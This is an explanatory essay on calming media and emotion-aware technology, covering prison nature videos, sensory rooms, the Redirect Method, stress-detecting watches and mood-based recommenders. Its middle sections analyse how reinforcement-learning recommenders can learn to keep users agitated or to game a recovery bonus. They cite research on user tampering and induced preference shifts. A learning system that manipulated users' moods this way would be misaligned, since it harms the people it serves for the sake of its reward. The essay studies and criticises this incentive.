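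Other prisons did not wait for such comparisons, and by August 2017 seven states had similar programmes running or in development, according to the Sustainability in Prisons Project's *Nature Imagery in Prisons Project* (2017). In *Window dressing*, Augustine, Barragan and colleagues (2021) found that the idea had gone badly in Washington State, where they interviewed 106 men in solitary confinement and 77 staff in 2017. Three prisons had nature rooms, but only one of the 106 men had ever been in one. Officers took three to five minutes to strap his hands and feet to a chair, which made him think of a lethal injection. An officer then chose a video for him from a short list. It was a five-minute loop of a moose standing in a lake. He called the experience "horrible".

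This man had a nature video but little freedom, and it's hard to imagine the video making up for the straps. His account supports Mears's view, though one account can't prove it. A prison that copies only the projector and the videos may be leaving out what helped.

### Sensory rooms in psychiatric wards

Psychiatric wards have tried sensory rooms, where patients can use adjustable lights, music, images or vibrating chairs to calm themselves. Hospitals hope these rooms will reduce seclusion (locking a patient alone in a room) and physical restraint. Many of the rooms combine several kinds of stimulation, so studies of them provide little evidence about video alone, but they do test whether calming patients also reduces seclusion and restraint.

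Dawson, Hawke and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a Sensory Room in a Psychiatric Intensive Care Unit*, studied an eight-bed unit in Adelaide. Ten months after the room opened, seclusion had fallen 83%, from 75.0 episodes per 1,000 occupied bed days to 12.8. Seven months later, the rate had risen to 46.5. None of the differences was statistically significant, and use of as-needed medication barely changed.

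Such a large drop could mean little because the monthly counts varied so widely. Before the room opened, the unit recorded 2 seclusion episodes in September 2021 and 32 in October. It recorded 20 in May 2023 and none in June. In a unit this small, one or two very disturbed patients could account for a month's total. A hospital that checked only once after opening its room could easily have concluded that the room worked.

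Results from other studies are mixed. Dawson and colleagues cite a review by Haig and Hallett in which one of four studies found less seclusion and one of two found less restraint. *Methods and Strategies for Reducing Seclusion and Restraint*, a review of care for children and adolescents, describes a New Zealand unit where seclusion episodes fell significantly in the six months after a room opened. In an American unit, restraint fell by 26.5% and seclusion by 32.8%, though no significance test was reported. Episodes there lasted longer on average.

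An Australian study in the same review compared 56 adolescents who used a sensory room with 56 who did not. Users were less distressed afterwards, and those with a history of aggression improved most. The room therefore seems to have helped the patients it was most meant for, but the rate of seclusion, in which staff lock a patient up, did not differ significantly between the groups.

Limited access to the room may be part of the reason. Two clinicians had to stay with each patient in the Adelaide room, and the unit had only five nurses on duty by day and four at night. Patients complained about the wait. A room that takes hours to arrange can help a patient who is distressed for an afternoon, but it can't prevent a fight that starts within two minutes. Staff may also be least willing to take patients to the room when they are closest to violence.

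Sensory equipment and video don't suit every patient. In *De-escalation of conflict in forensic mental health inpatient settings*, many male patients found sensory equipment patronising and unsuitable for their age or sex. They recommended more individual versions, such as boxes of items that patients choose themselves. One of the Adelaide staff had heard of a patient who became more overwhelmed by what was on the screen.

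### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method uses video to reach people who may be at risk of violence but are not in custody. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed it with the London company Moonshot and piloted it in 2015 and 2016 on people looking for Islamic State propaganda. It tries to change what people believe rather than how agitated they are. This makes sense for someone who has calmly planned an attack for weeks, because a calming video of a lake would not stop them.

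Moonshot draws up a list of search terms that suggest an interest in extremism. When someone searches for one of them, an advertisement appears with the results. It links to a playlist, which may include videos of former extremists, videos of religious figures arguing against violence, or other videos that answer extremist claims. Moonshot often uses videos made for other purposes.

The Intercept (2016) reported that the pilot targeted 320,000 people over eight weeks, using 1,700 keywords. They watched more than half a million minutes of video in total, or about a minute and a half per person. YouTube (2017) later announced a version for its own search results and described the model as proven.

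The pilot had shown that the advertisements could get people to click. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, reviewed a later American campaign in 2018, and Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) reports the figures. People clicked on 3.2% of the advertisements aimed at jihadist searches and 2.2% of those aimed at far-right searches, against an industry average of 3.2%. They then watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND could not show whether the campaign changed what they believed or did.

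Even the click rates can look good or bad depending on the benchmark. Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018) reports that Moonshot redirected 1,300 people in 56,000 attempts, or 2.3%, and that this was 20% better than the average Google search advertisement. By RAND's benchmark, the same rate would be below average.

Moonshot still relies mainly on measures of this kind. *The Redirect Method (TRM)* (2023), its entry in the Radicalisation Awareness Network's European Union collection of anti-extremism projects, describes campaigns in more than 39 countries. It lists impressions, clicks, watch time and pages viewed as typical measures, and says that together they allow a rigorous evaluation of impact. These measures can show whether a campaign reached people and held their attention, but not whether it changed their minds. Someone may click out of curiosity, watch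 for thirty seconds, decide that the speaker is a traitor and go back to what he was looking for.

There is a little evidence about what people do after watching the videos. A practitioner told WNYC Studios that, in a small sample, people tended to engage less with Islamic State material after a campaign. He did not claim to have found a complete solution, but he counted three minutes spent on his videos as a win because the viewer could have spent them on propaganda. That is a reasonable but modest benefit, and it requires people to watch the videos instead of propaganda, not in addition to it.

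Moonshot also tried advertisements for mental health services, and Axios reports that people searching for extremist material were 48% more likely to click on them than a control group was. A click is not a change in behaviour, but it could lead to a conversation with a counsellor. Platforms can also measure effects more directly than by counting clicks. In *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech*, Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2023) studied the effects of messages against extremism on a high-risk Facebook audience using A/B testing, which compares people who receive different versions of a service.

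In a review of the wider field, *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns targeting terrorism*, Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024) examined 30 evaluations of 25 real campaigns and concluded that evidence of effectiveness remains limited. One difficulty is that very few people who search for extremist material ever attack anyone, so proving that a method prevents attacks would require a very large trial. Researchers will probably have to measure intermediate outcomes instead, such as later searches, posts and contact with counsellors.

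### Whether people in custody can refuse

Unlike app users, who can delete an app they dislike, prisoners can't leave. The general requirements for consent still apply in custody, but the first thing to check there is what a person loses by saying no.

At Snake River, a man who refused a video seems to have lost little, since he could still use the exercise room. In Washington, staff usually made men choose between the nature room and the outdoor yard. A man could turn down the video without penalty, but watching it usually meant giving up time outdoors, even if the yard was bare concrete.

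Prisoners may also worry about how staff will interpret a refusal. Release from Washington's solitary units depends on completing assigned programmes and avoiding rule violations, so prisoners have a reason to accept whatever officers suggest. Asking for the video could also be risky. One officer told Augustine and colleagues that about 90% of the men in segregation would use such requests to disrupt the staff's routine. If officers treat a refusal as defiance and a request as manipulation, a prisoner could get into trouble for either.

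People in solitary do refuse requests when they expect no penalty. Augustine and colleagues approached 173 men for interviews and promised that declining would not affect them, and 67 declined. A prison could check its own programme by counting refusals. If almost nobody turns down an officer's offer of a calming video, the videos may be popular, or the men may not feel able to say no.

Staff should still offer videos in some cases, even though consent in custody is imperfect. Some Adelaide patients valued being asked whether they wanted to use the sensory room, because they didn't always think of it themselves when overwhelmed. An officer who notices a man pacing and offers him a video may be doing him a kindness, as long as the man keeps his yard time and can refuse without consequences.

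### Relief or a reason to keep solitary confinement

Craig Haney, a psychologist who studies solitary confinement, told *Scientific American* that he would hate to see the Snake River study used to justify keeping prisoners away from real nature. *Nature videos improve solitary behavior* (Goodall, 2018), an article in a newspaper written by prisoners, reports that Haney also distinguishes a prisoner's mood from whether his treatment is making him suffer. A prisoner can enjoy a 45-minute ocean video and still be deteriorating mentally during the other 23 hours of the day.

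Nadkarni answers that an ecologist can't change mass incarceration but can bring some of nature's benefits to people inside it. This is persuasive with respect to prisoners' immediate interests. If a video spares a prisoner an afternoon of misery, or a struggle with officers in riot gear, withholding it to make solitary confinement look as bad as possible would make him suffer for somebody else's campaign. Stuart Grassian, a psychiatrist who has also studied solitary confinement, thought it made sense that the videos would help, because any enrichment that holds attention matters in such bare surroundings.

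Haney worries about what officials will do next, and that worry is hard to dismiss. Augustine and colleagues argue that softening solitary confinement can strengthen the practice and make its harms harder to see and challenge. Prisoners' anger is partly a sign that something is wrong with their living conditions. If videos reduce the shouting without changing those conditions, officials have one less reason to improve them. The prison also has its own interest in keeping prisoners quiet. A manager at Snake River told *Scientific American* that the video room had saved thousands of dollars in medical costs from fights and self-harm.

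Both arguments can be right, since the same video can relieve a prisoner today and help to keep the block open next year. Which effect is larger depends on how the prison responds to calmer behaviour. To find out, a prison would need to track self-harm, psychiatric symptoms and how long men stay in solitary, as well as disciplinary referrals. If better behaviour gets the men out sooner, the videos help them as well as the guards.

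*Informing the redesign of psychiatric seclusion rooms* describes a study in which 30 people who had experienced seclusion rated pictures of possible wall designs. They found nature-themed walls more restful than plain white ones, especially an image of grassy dunes by the sea. But in interviews they also asked for things that new decor can't provide, including control over the room, clearer communication and respectful care.

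Leon Digard of the Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit, told the *Los Angeles Times* that nature videos had obvious value in solitary confinement. But he said prisons would do better to offer them earlier, to the general population, which might keep people out of solitary altogether. Oregon had begun something like this at its women's prison, where women with access to a television could watch a nature channel at any hour, whether or not they looked agitated, and could turn it off.

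## Reading a person's state and picking the next item

When officers at Snake River offered a video to a man who was pacing his cell, they judged his state by looking at him, and he could correct them by saying no. A media app has to estimate a person's state from signals such as face, voice, pulse or behaviour, which researchers call emotion inference, and then choose an item. The person often doesn't know about either step. Errors in the estimate carry over into the choice, so an app that misjudges who is stressed can't soothe the right people.

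### Asking, behaviour and voice

Researchers still check most other methods against people's own reports of how they feel. In ecological momentary assessment, they collect these reports through short questionnaires sent several times a day. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) used data from students who received four a day for 85 days. A streaming service that tried this would annoy its users. Asking also fails if people can be in a mood without noticing it, as Morris believed, and answers given later may reflect what people think should relax them, as the ratings of the lake video did.

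The company already records users' behaviour on the app, and this requires no effort from them. Hasan and Bunescu (2025) reviewed 207 papers in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* and found that systems designed around mood infer it from behaviour, context and past use. But one behaviour can have many causes. Someone scrolling quickly may be irritated, bored, or looking for a clip they saw yesterday.

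An app can also mistake a brief emotion for a mood. A man whose team has just scored will soon settle down, so his excitement is no reason to rearrange his feed for the whole evening.

A raised voice is good evidence of arousal but a poor guide to its cause, since people shout at football matches as well as in arguments. Developers often train voice classifiers on recordings of actors, who tend to express anger more clearly than people who are really angry. Voice is also of little use when someone watches clips alone without speaking.

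### Whether faces reveal emotion

Software that reads emotion from faces is usually based on the assumption that each emotion has a typical expression, such as a scowl for anger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for this assumption and found that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger, such as concentration. Software can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong that the person is angry.

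A later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found that six basic emotions came with their full predicted expression only about 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%.

Other researchers see more regularity in facial expressions. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used software to analyse about six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations across world regions. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show what anyone in the videos felt, and the software had learned its categories from human raters.

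The two sets of findings are compatible. Expressions can follow a pattern across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to how one person feels on a given evening, which is what an app has to estimate. Farina suggests in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that training software on a single person's typical expressions might improve its accuracy. That seems more promising than a universal list of expressions, though the user would first have to label many of his own expressions.

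### Smartwatches in the laboratory and in daily life

Watches detect stress well in the laboratory. According to *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025), a consumer Garmin watch reached an AUROC of up to 0.961 for stress caused by mental arithmetic. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen stressed moment a higher score than a randomly chosen unstressed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

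Stress detection performs much worse outside the laboratory. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) describes a model that reads the optical pulse sensor found in most smartwatches. Its F1 score, which combines the share of stressed moments a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.876 on laboratory data and 0.540 on data from daily life. The laboratory data came from 15 people following a script, while the daily-life data came from 120 people who wore a watch for up to 100 days. In daily life, people exercise, wash their hands, and encounter unplanned stress.

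In *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings*, Abdel-Ghaffar, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2025) tested an arousal detector that Google built for a Fitbit watch. They tested it on 45 people during a mock job interview with surprise arithmetic, and on 87 people during a week of ordinary life. All the participants were Google employees, as were the researchers. The detector combined heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, skin conductance and skin temperature. The software discarded minutes when the wearer seemed to be exercising or had a wet or loose watch.

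A stress detector's sensitivity is the share of stressed minutes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unstressed minutes that it does not flag. In the laboratory, the default threshold gave a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 71%. Users disliked false alarms, so Google shipped a stricter threshold, which raised specificity to 90% but cut sensitivity to 42%. In daily life, sensitivity was 47% and specificity was 91%, and only 47% of the minutes that the watch flagged as stressed matched what people reported.

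Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 85% in daily life. But the published rates imply that people were stressed in only about 15% of the labelled minutes, so a watch that never raised an alarm would also have been right about 85% of the time.

The average of sensitivity and specificity, a fairer measure, was 69%. The researchers counted an alarm as correct if it came within ten minutes of reported stress, so randomly timed alarms would have scored 63%. The improvement over chance was statistically significant but small.

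Other studies suggest that part of the problem is what watches measure. Siepe and colleagues compared Garmin readings with what 781 students reported over three months. The two agreed well on sleep and less well on tiredness, and for most students the watch's stress readings had little or no relation to the stress they reported. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which Garmin's stress score was associated with fairly intense positive moods but not with tense, unpleasant ones. In another study it covers, heart rate alone tracked reported stress better than the Garmin score did.

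The simplest explanation is that the watch responds to arousal and its makers label the result "stress". The University of Marburg's *new publication about ema* gives this explanation and notes that the watch can't distinguish stress from happy excitement. One of the researchers says in a statement from Leiden University (2025) that the stress readings are clearly not an objective measure of perceived stress, and recommends adding people's own reports to wearable data.

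### How many alarms are right

Suppose the watch in the running example performs better than Google's detector did, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its owner is stressed 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 readings, 100 come when he is stressed, and the watch flags 80 of them. The other 900 come when he isn't, and it wrongly flags 180. The share of alarms that are right is:

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

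More than two-thirds of the alarms are wrong because the man is unstressed far more often than he is stressed. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 91% for half the alarms to be right. If he were stressed 30% of the time, 63% of the alarms would be right with the same watch. A detector will therefore look better when tested on people in crisis than on the general public.

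An app could wait for two alarms in a row, although it would then miss more real stress. If the errors were independent, 64% of these double alarms would be right. But errors are rarely independent, because someone who has just run for a bus or is watching a penalty shoot-out will still have a fast pulse at the next reading.

How much the errors matter depends on what the app does after an alarm. Offering a calm playlist to someone who doesn't need it wastes a few seconds. Silently replacing their feed does more harm, because they can't correct a mistake they don't know about. It seems best for the app to respond to an alarm by asking the user a question, and to ask only occasionally.

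### Playlists that start with the user's choice

Deezer, a French music service, avoids most of these problems by letting users choose a mood. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which extends Flow, an older feature that plays an endless personal mix. Users had complained that Flow played songs "at the wrong time", such as calm music during a party. They can now pick one of six moods from a wheel: Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, or You & Me.

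The system then finds songs that suit both the person and the mood:

1. Deezer's software places users and songs on a kind of map, based on what people have listened to. Songs near a user are ones he will probably like.
2. Professional curators label thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each mood.
3. Software converts the sound of each song into 256 numbers, and six classifiers trained on the curators' labels give the song a score from 0 to 1 for each mood.
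4. When a user picks a mood, the system takes songs near him on the map and keeps those whose score for that mood exceeds a threshold. If too few remain, it plays songs chosen in advance.

Deezer's mood descriptions mostly name a goal, although Bontempelli and colleagues say that users select their current mood. The description of Chill, for example, offers music to "help you unwind". A user who picks Chill has told the app what he wants, so the app doesn't need to infer how he feels. Melancholy is for people who want a good cry, so an app that automatically cheered up anyone who seemed sad would give these users the opposite of what they want.

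Deezer saw a larger share of listeners using Flow after the change, and Motivation was the most popular mood. These results measure how much people used the feature, not how it affected their mood, so we don't know whether those who picked Chill became any calmer. The mood labels came from curators' judgement of how songs sound, not from listeners' reactions.

Music therapists use the iso principle, which means starting with music that matches a person's mood and moving gradually towards the mood they want. For an angry man, a playlist might start loud and fast and be quiet by the tenth song. This could hold his attention better than starting with a lullaby. But according to mood management theory, exciting content tends to keep agitated people agitated, so if he stops after three loud songs, the playlist may only have kept him angry. A system that only matched his mood would carry this risk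 however long he listened.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning

Deezer's system uses the mood scores according to rules that people wrote in advance. Other systems learn from results which item to show, often with a method called a contextual bandit. Before each choice, the software receives facts about the situation, called the context, such as the time of day and whether the watch has raised an alarm. It estimates the reward from each available item, usually shows the one with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate after observing the result. Sometimes it tries another item to learn more, so some stressed users will get clips that turn out to be bad for them.

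The reward is whatever number the designers choose, such as minutes watched or the user's own rating of how calm he feels. A standard bandit maximises the reward from the current choice and does not account for how today's clip will affect the user's state tomorrow.

Reinforcement learning includes that later effect. It has four main parts:

- The state is what the system uses to describe the person now, such as "stressed" or "calm".
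- The action is the item it shows.
- The reward is the number it receives afterwards.
- The horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards.

Designers often set the horizon with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The system then chooses actions to maximise:

first reward + γ × second reward + γ² × third reward + …

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts and the system behaves like a bandit. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away still counts for more than a third of its full value.

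A longer planning horizon seems desirable in a calming app, because relief should last longer than one clip. But if the system is rewarded for watch time, a longer horizon can lead it to upset people.

### A toy model of the horizon

In this example, a user starts each session either stressed or calm, and a system shows him either a soothing or an agitating item. The numbers below are invented.

| User's state | Soothing item | Agitating item |
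|---|---|---|
| Stressed | Stays 14 minutes; half the time he is calm next session | Stays 12 minutes; he is still stressed next session |
| Calm | Stays 6 minutes; he is still calm next session | Stays 5 minutes; half the time he is stressed next session |

Soothing items hold the user longer in both states, so a system that maximises the length of the next session always picks a soothing item. The user soon becomes calm and stays calm, and his sessions settle at 6 minutes.

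A system that maximises session length over the long run always agitates the user. It gives up a minute or two each session, but the user becomes stressed and stays stressed, and his sessions settle at 12 minutes. If the system soothed him only when he was stressed and agitated him only when he was calm, he would spend half his sessions in each state, and they would average 9.5 minutes.

This takes little foresight, as measured by the discount factor γ. Under the mixed plan of soothing the user when he is stressed and agitating him when he is calm, his chance of being stressed next session is 50% whatever his state now. A session that starts with him stressed is therefore worth 14 − 5 = 9 minutes more than one that starts with him calm. An agitating item makes him 50 percentage points more likely to start the next session stressed than a soothing one does, so the later gain is γ × ½ × 9 =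 4.5γ minutes.

Agitating a calm user loses the system 1 minute now, and later gains outweigh that loss once γ exceeds about 0.22. For a stressed user, the loss is 2 minutes and the threshold is about 0.44. The system therefore always soothes below 0.22, soothes stressed users and agitates calm ones between the two values, and always agitates above 0.44. At γ = 0.44, the next session counts for less than half as much as the present one, so even a fairly short-sighted system can do best by keeping people upset.

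The result depends on how long calm users stay. If they stayed 13 minutes for soothing items instead of 6, always soothing would settle at 13 minutes and beat always agitating at every horizon. The model also leaves out how often people return. If calm users opened the app twice as often as stressed ones, always soothing and always agitating would each produce 12 minutes of use over the same period. The next section covers field evidence on whether real feeds resemble the harmful version.

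A system also does not need to know a user's state to always show them agitating content. It could learn to do this from watch time, without a camera, a smartwatch or a category called "stressed". Legal limits on emotion inference would therefore not be enough to remove the incentive to agitate users.

### A recommender that gets a bonus for recovery

One possible fix is to include mood in the reward. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that does this. While a user seems fine, it ranks videos by how likely he is to watch them. If his dominant emotion seems negative or neutral for three or more consecutive days, a reinforcement-learning agent takes over until his mood improves.

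The agent's reward has three parts. The first is engagement, such as watch time. The second is a fixed bonus when the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. The third is a reward for changes in behaviour that seem to improve mood, according to a statistical analysis. The discount factor is 0.95 and each step is a day.

Jain and colleagues tested the system entirely in simulation, with 1,000 users over 30 days. They report that users spent an average of 2.14 days in negative states, compared with 5.22 under a system that ranked by engagement alone, and that engagement fell by only 2.25%. They also report that their software classified emotions with 98.3% accuracy.

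That accuracy figure measures how well the software reproduced the researchers' labels, not how well it recognises feelings, since the simulated users had none. The researchers grouped simulated days by behaviour, gave each group an emotional label, and trained the software to reproduce the labels from much the same behaviour. They labelled high interaction with steady viewing "happy", low engagement "disappointed", and a lot of scrolling with little watching "stressed". Under these rules, a real person having a furious argument in the comments could count as happy, while someone who calmly used the app less could count as disappointed. Rewarding "happiness" defined this way partly means rewarding engagement again.

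The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. In a second comparison, where the researchers switched off parts of the reward, the full system left users with about 15 negative days instead of the earlier 2.14. Removing the emotional part of the reward raised that to 15.45 and made recovery slightly faster, although the researchers describe it as slower. So the simulation is weak evidence that the design works, even for simulated users.

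In the toy model, a recovery bonus can also reward the system for agitating a calm user so that it can soothe him again. Suppose the system earns a bonus, equivalent to some number of extra minutes, each time a stressed user becomes calm. If it always soothes him, it earns the bonus only once, because he then stays calm. If it soothes him when he is stressed and agitates him when he is calm, he recovers in one session out of four on average. This cycle becomes the best long-run plan if the bonus is worth more than 10 minutes. No bonus, however large, would make always soothing the best plan.

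Jain and colleagues' proposed design limits this problem because the agent takes over only after several bad days. A better reward would credit the agent for each session in which the user is calm, whether or not he has just recovered. In the toy model, always soothing the user becomes the best policy when that credit exceeds 7 minutes per calm session. If the system relies on the watch with 80% sensitivity and specificity, the credit has to exceed about 12 minutes, because the watch sometimes classifies stressed users as calm and calm users as stressed.

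A larger reward can compensate for random errors in reading the user's state, but not for consistent ones. If the watch consistently registers delight as stress, the system will learn to avoid whatever delights the user. The system could also get its reward by showing clips so dull that the user's pulse slows while he is still brooding about an argument.

### Changing how a video looks

Another approach changes how videos look instead of which ones play. In *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026) built an Android app that makes Instagram videos less arousing as they play. A small model on the phone processes one frame in every 60 and outputs settings for features such as colour, contrast and sharpness. The app applies these settings to the whole picture, making it resemble a faded photograph. It moves gradually from one group of settings to the next so that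 viewers don't see sudden jumps.

The researchers tested the effect on 54 people using still images, not video. The test used 12 Instagram pictures in five versions: the original, three strengths of edit, and black and white. Average reported arousal was 4.55 for the originals, 4.36 for the mildest edit and 4.19 for black and white. The effect of the mildest edit was small (d = 0.30). People also found the edited pictures slightly less pleasant and lower in quality, though they rated the mildest edit higher in quality than black and white.

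The app applies the same target to everyone instead of estimating each user's state. This makes it less personal but avoids errors in inferring emotion. Users activate it themselves and can see when it is running, and the processing stays on the phone. Rochi and colleagues warn that a company could secretly use the same technique to manipulate what users perceive, or to raise their arousal and keep them watching.

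A company might well be tempted to do that. The app is meant to help people spend less time online, and the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which less arousing images reduced both viewers' arousal and the time they spent on a feed. If that holds more widely, calming users will often reduce a platform's engagement somewhat, as it does in the toy model.

### Incentives to change the user

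The toy model is a small example of a problem that researchers have studied mainly in users' preferences. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how software can raise its own score by changing the people or data it will deal with later. A recommender, for example, can raise its score by predicting what users want or by making their wants easier to predict.

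In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a recommender of political content. The recommender consistently learned that polarising simulated users early made its later recommendations more successful. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued that a system trained on long-run engagement has an incentive to shift people's preferences, and that designers should estimate those shifts before releasing the system.

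These theoretical arguments and simulations show that the incentive can exist, but not how often it affects what real recommenders do. Moods may be easier to change than preferences, though. Changing someone's politics could take months, so a system would benefit from it only over a long horizon. A mood can change within one session and last into the next, which is why a discount factor of only 0.44 was enough to create the incentive in the toy model.

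### Possible remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is a short planning horizon, which works in the toy model, but partly by luck. If an agitating item held a stressed user for 15 minutes instead of 12, even a system with no foresight would agitate him and keep him stressed.

A short horizon can also fail because of how people choose between systems. Krueger and colleagues tested learners meant to maximise only their immediate reward. An outer process that compared learners and kept the most successful could bring back the long-run incentive. Companies do something similar when they run two versions of a feed for a month and keep the one with more watch time. In the toy model, that test would select the version that always agitates, even if neither version looked beyond the next session.

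Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learning algorithms between groups of users, so that no algorithm benefits from the changes it has made to its users. This worked in their tests. It would be harder on a platform where one model serves everyone, because moving the model would not separate it from the users it had changed.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a more direct fix, in which designers mark part of the world, such as the user's mood, as delicate and train the system to ignore any reward that comes from changing it. This is attractive for an ordinary recommender, although it needs a reliable model of how content affects mood. It doesn't suit a calming app, because it also removes the incentive to calm the user.

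Carroll and colleagues instead penalise shifts outside a safe range, which could be based on how people would change without the system's interference. This could allow some calming while preventing the system from deliberately upsetting people. But somebody has to decide what counts as no interference. For the man with the smartwatch, it might be an evening with a random feed, last month's feed or no phone, and his mood could be quite different in each case. Their experiments were also simulations, and an estimate based on past data may fail when a new system does something that no earlier one did.

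*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a later paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), examines whose preferences should count when a system can change them. It compares eight ways of defining the system's goal, and each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The same problem arises with an angry man who wants to watch street fights now and will wish tomorrow that he hadn't. The best available answer seems to be to ask him in advance, while he is calm, though he may reasonably disagree with his earlier choice when he is angry.

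More accurate emotion inference would help with some of these remedies, since a system can't protect a mood it measures badly, but it would also make harmful influence more precise. Farina argues that fixing systems' lack of information about people's feelings may leave them with too much. How far designers should welcome better detectors therefore depends on whether the system is rewarded more for calming the user or for keeping him upset, since accuracy can hurt him in the second case.

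## What feeds built to maximise engagement do to mood

In the toy model of long-run incentives, a feed got more watch time by keeping its user stressed. The model used invented numbers, so it couldn't show whether real feeds upset people. Researchers have compared the posts that a platform's ranking picks with the posts people would otherwise see. They have also altered people's feeds, or had people leave a platform for weeks, and asked how they felt. Ranked posts make people angrier as they read, but the effects on their general mood have been tiny or undetectable.

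Most of these studies looked at Twitter, which became X in July 2023, and several took place during American election campaigns. They are therefore much better evidence about political posts than about comedy or animal videos.

### How a feed scores a post

A feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, so it needs a way to put them in order. Engagement-based ranking gives each post a single score. The software predicts how likely the user is to like the post, reply to it or keep watching it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds the results:

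score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + (weight of a minute × expected minutes of viewing) + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes two feeds ranked by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok, according to reports from December 2021, ranked videos using predictions of how long a user would watch and whether they would like or comment on the video.

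A feed can count an angry reply as interest. Suppose it has two posts to rank for the man with the smartwatch, and it gives 1 point for a like, 10 for a reply and 0.2 for a minute of viewing.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected viewing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter clip | 20% | 0.5% | 30 seconds | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.35 |
| Political post that insults people like him | 2% | 5% | 30 seconds | 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.62 |

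He is ten times as likely to like the otters, but the software shows him the insult first because he might reply to it. With these predictions, the insult ranks higher whenever a reply counts for more than four likes. If he replies, the software records a successful prediction and raises its estimate for similar posts, whether the reply is furious or grateful.

A company could ask users what they want, but Milli and colleagues point out that platforms rarely have this information, since few people answer surveys or press a "Do not recommend" button. Platforms do collect billions of clicks and replies, at no extra cost.

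### Anger on Twitter in 2023

Milli and colleagues studied whether Twitter's ranking showed people more upsetting tweets than they had chosen to see by following accounts. They recruited 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025, but the data are from before Twitter became X. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

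Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order. After each tweet they said how angry, sad, anxious and happy it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09. They also made readers happier, by 0.12. The ranking therefore seems to have favoured tweets that provoked emotion, especially anger. Among political tweets alone, the ranking raised readers' anger by 0.37 and the anger they saw in the tweets by 0.75.

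Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because companies test their rankings for whether users come back, and people presumably come back to things that make them feel good. Of their five main predictions, only this one failed.

Readers said they wanted tweets like the ranked ones slightly more than tweets like the latest ones (0.06), but for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so people can evidently stay longer with a feed even when they would rather not see its political posts.

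The audit measured reactions immediately after each tweet, so it doesn't show whether any anger lasted. Participants also had to read and rate about twenty tweets one at a time, when they would normally scroll past many of them, which could exaggerate the effect. But the comparison may hide part of the ranking's influence, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them. The ten latest tweets from those accounts are therefore not a sample of what someone would read if the ranking had never existed.

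### Replies to posts that people dislike

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at replies. It covered 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the method. Participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance. A browser extension collected their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which contains posts that X's software selects. The researchers measured which values the posts in each feed expressed.

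People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but X was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them.

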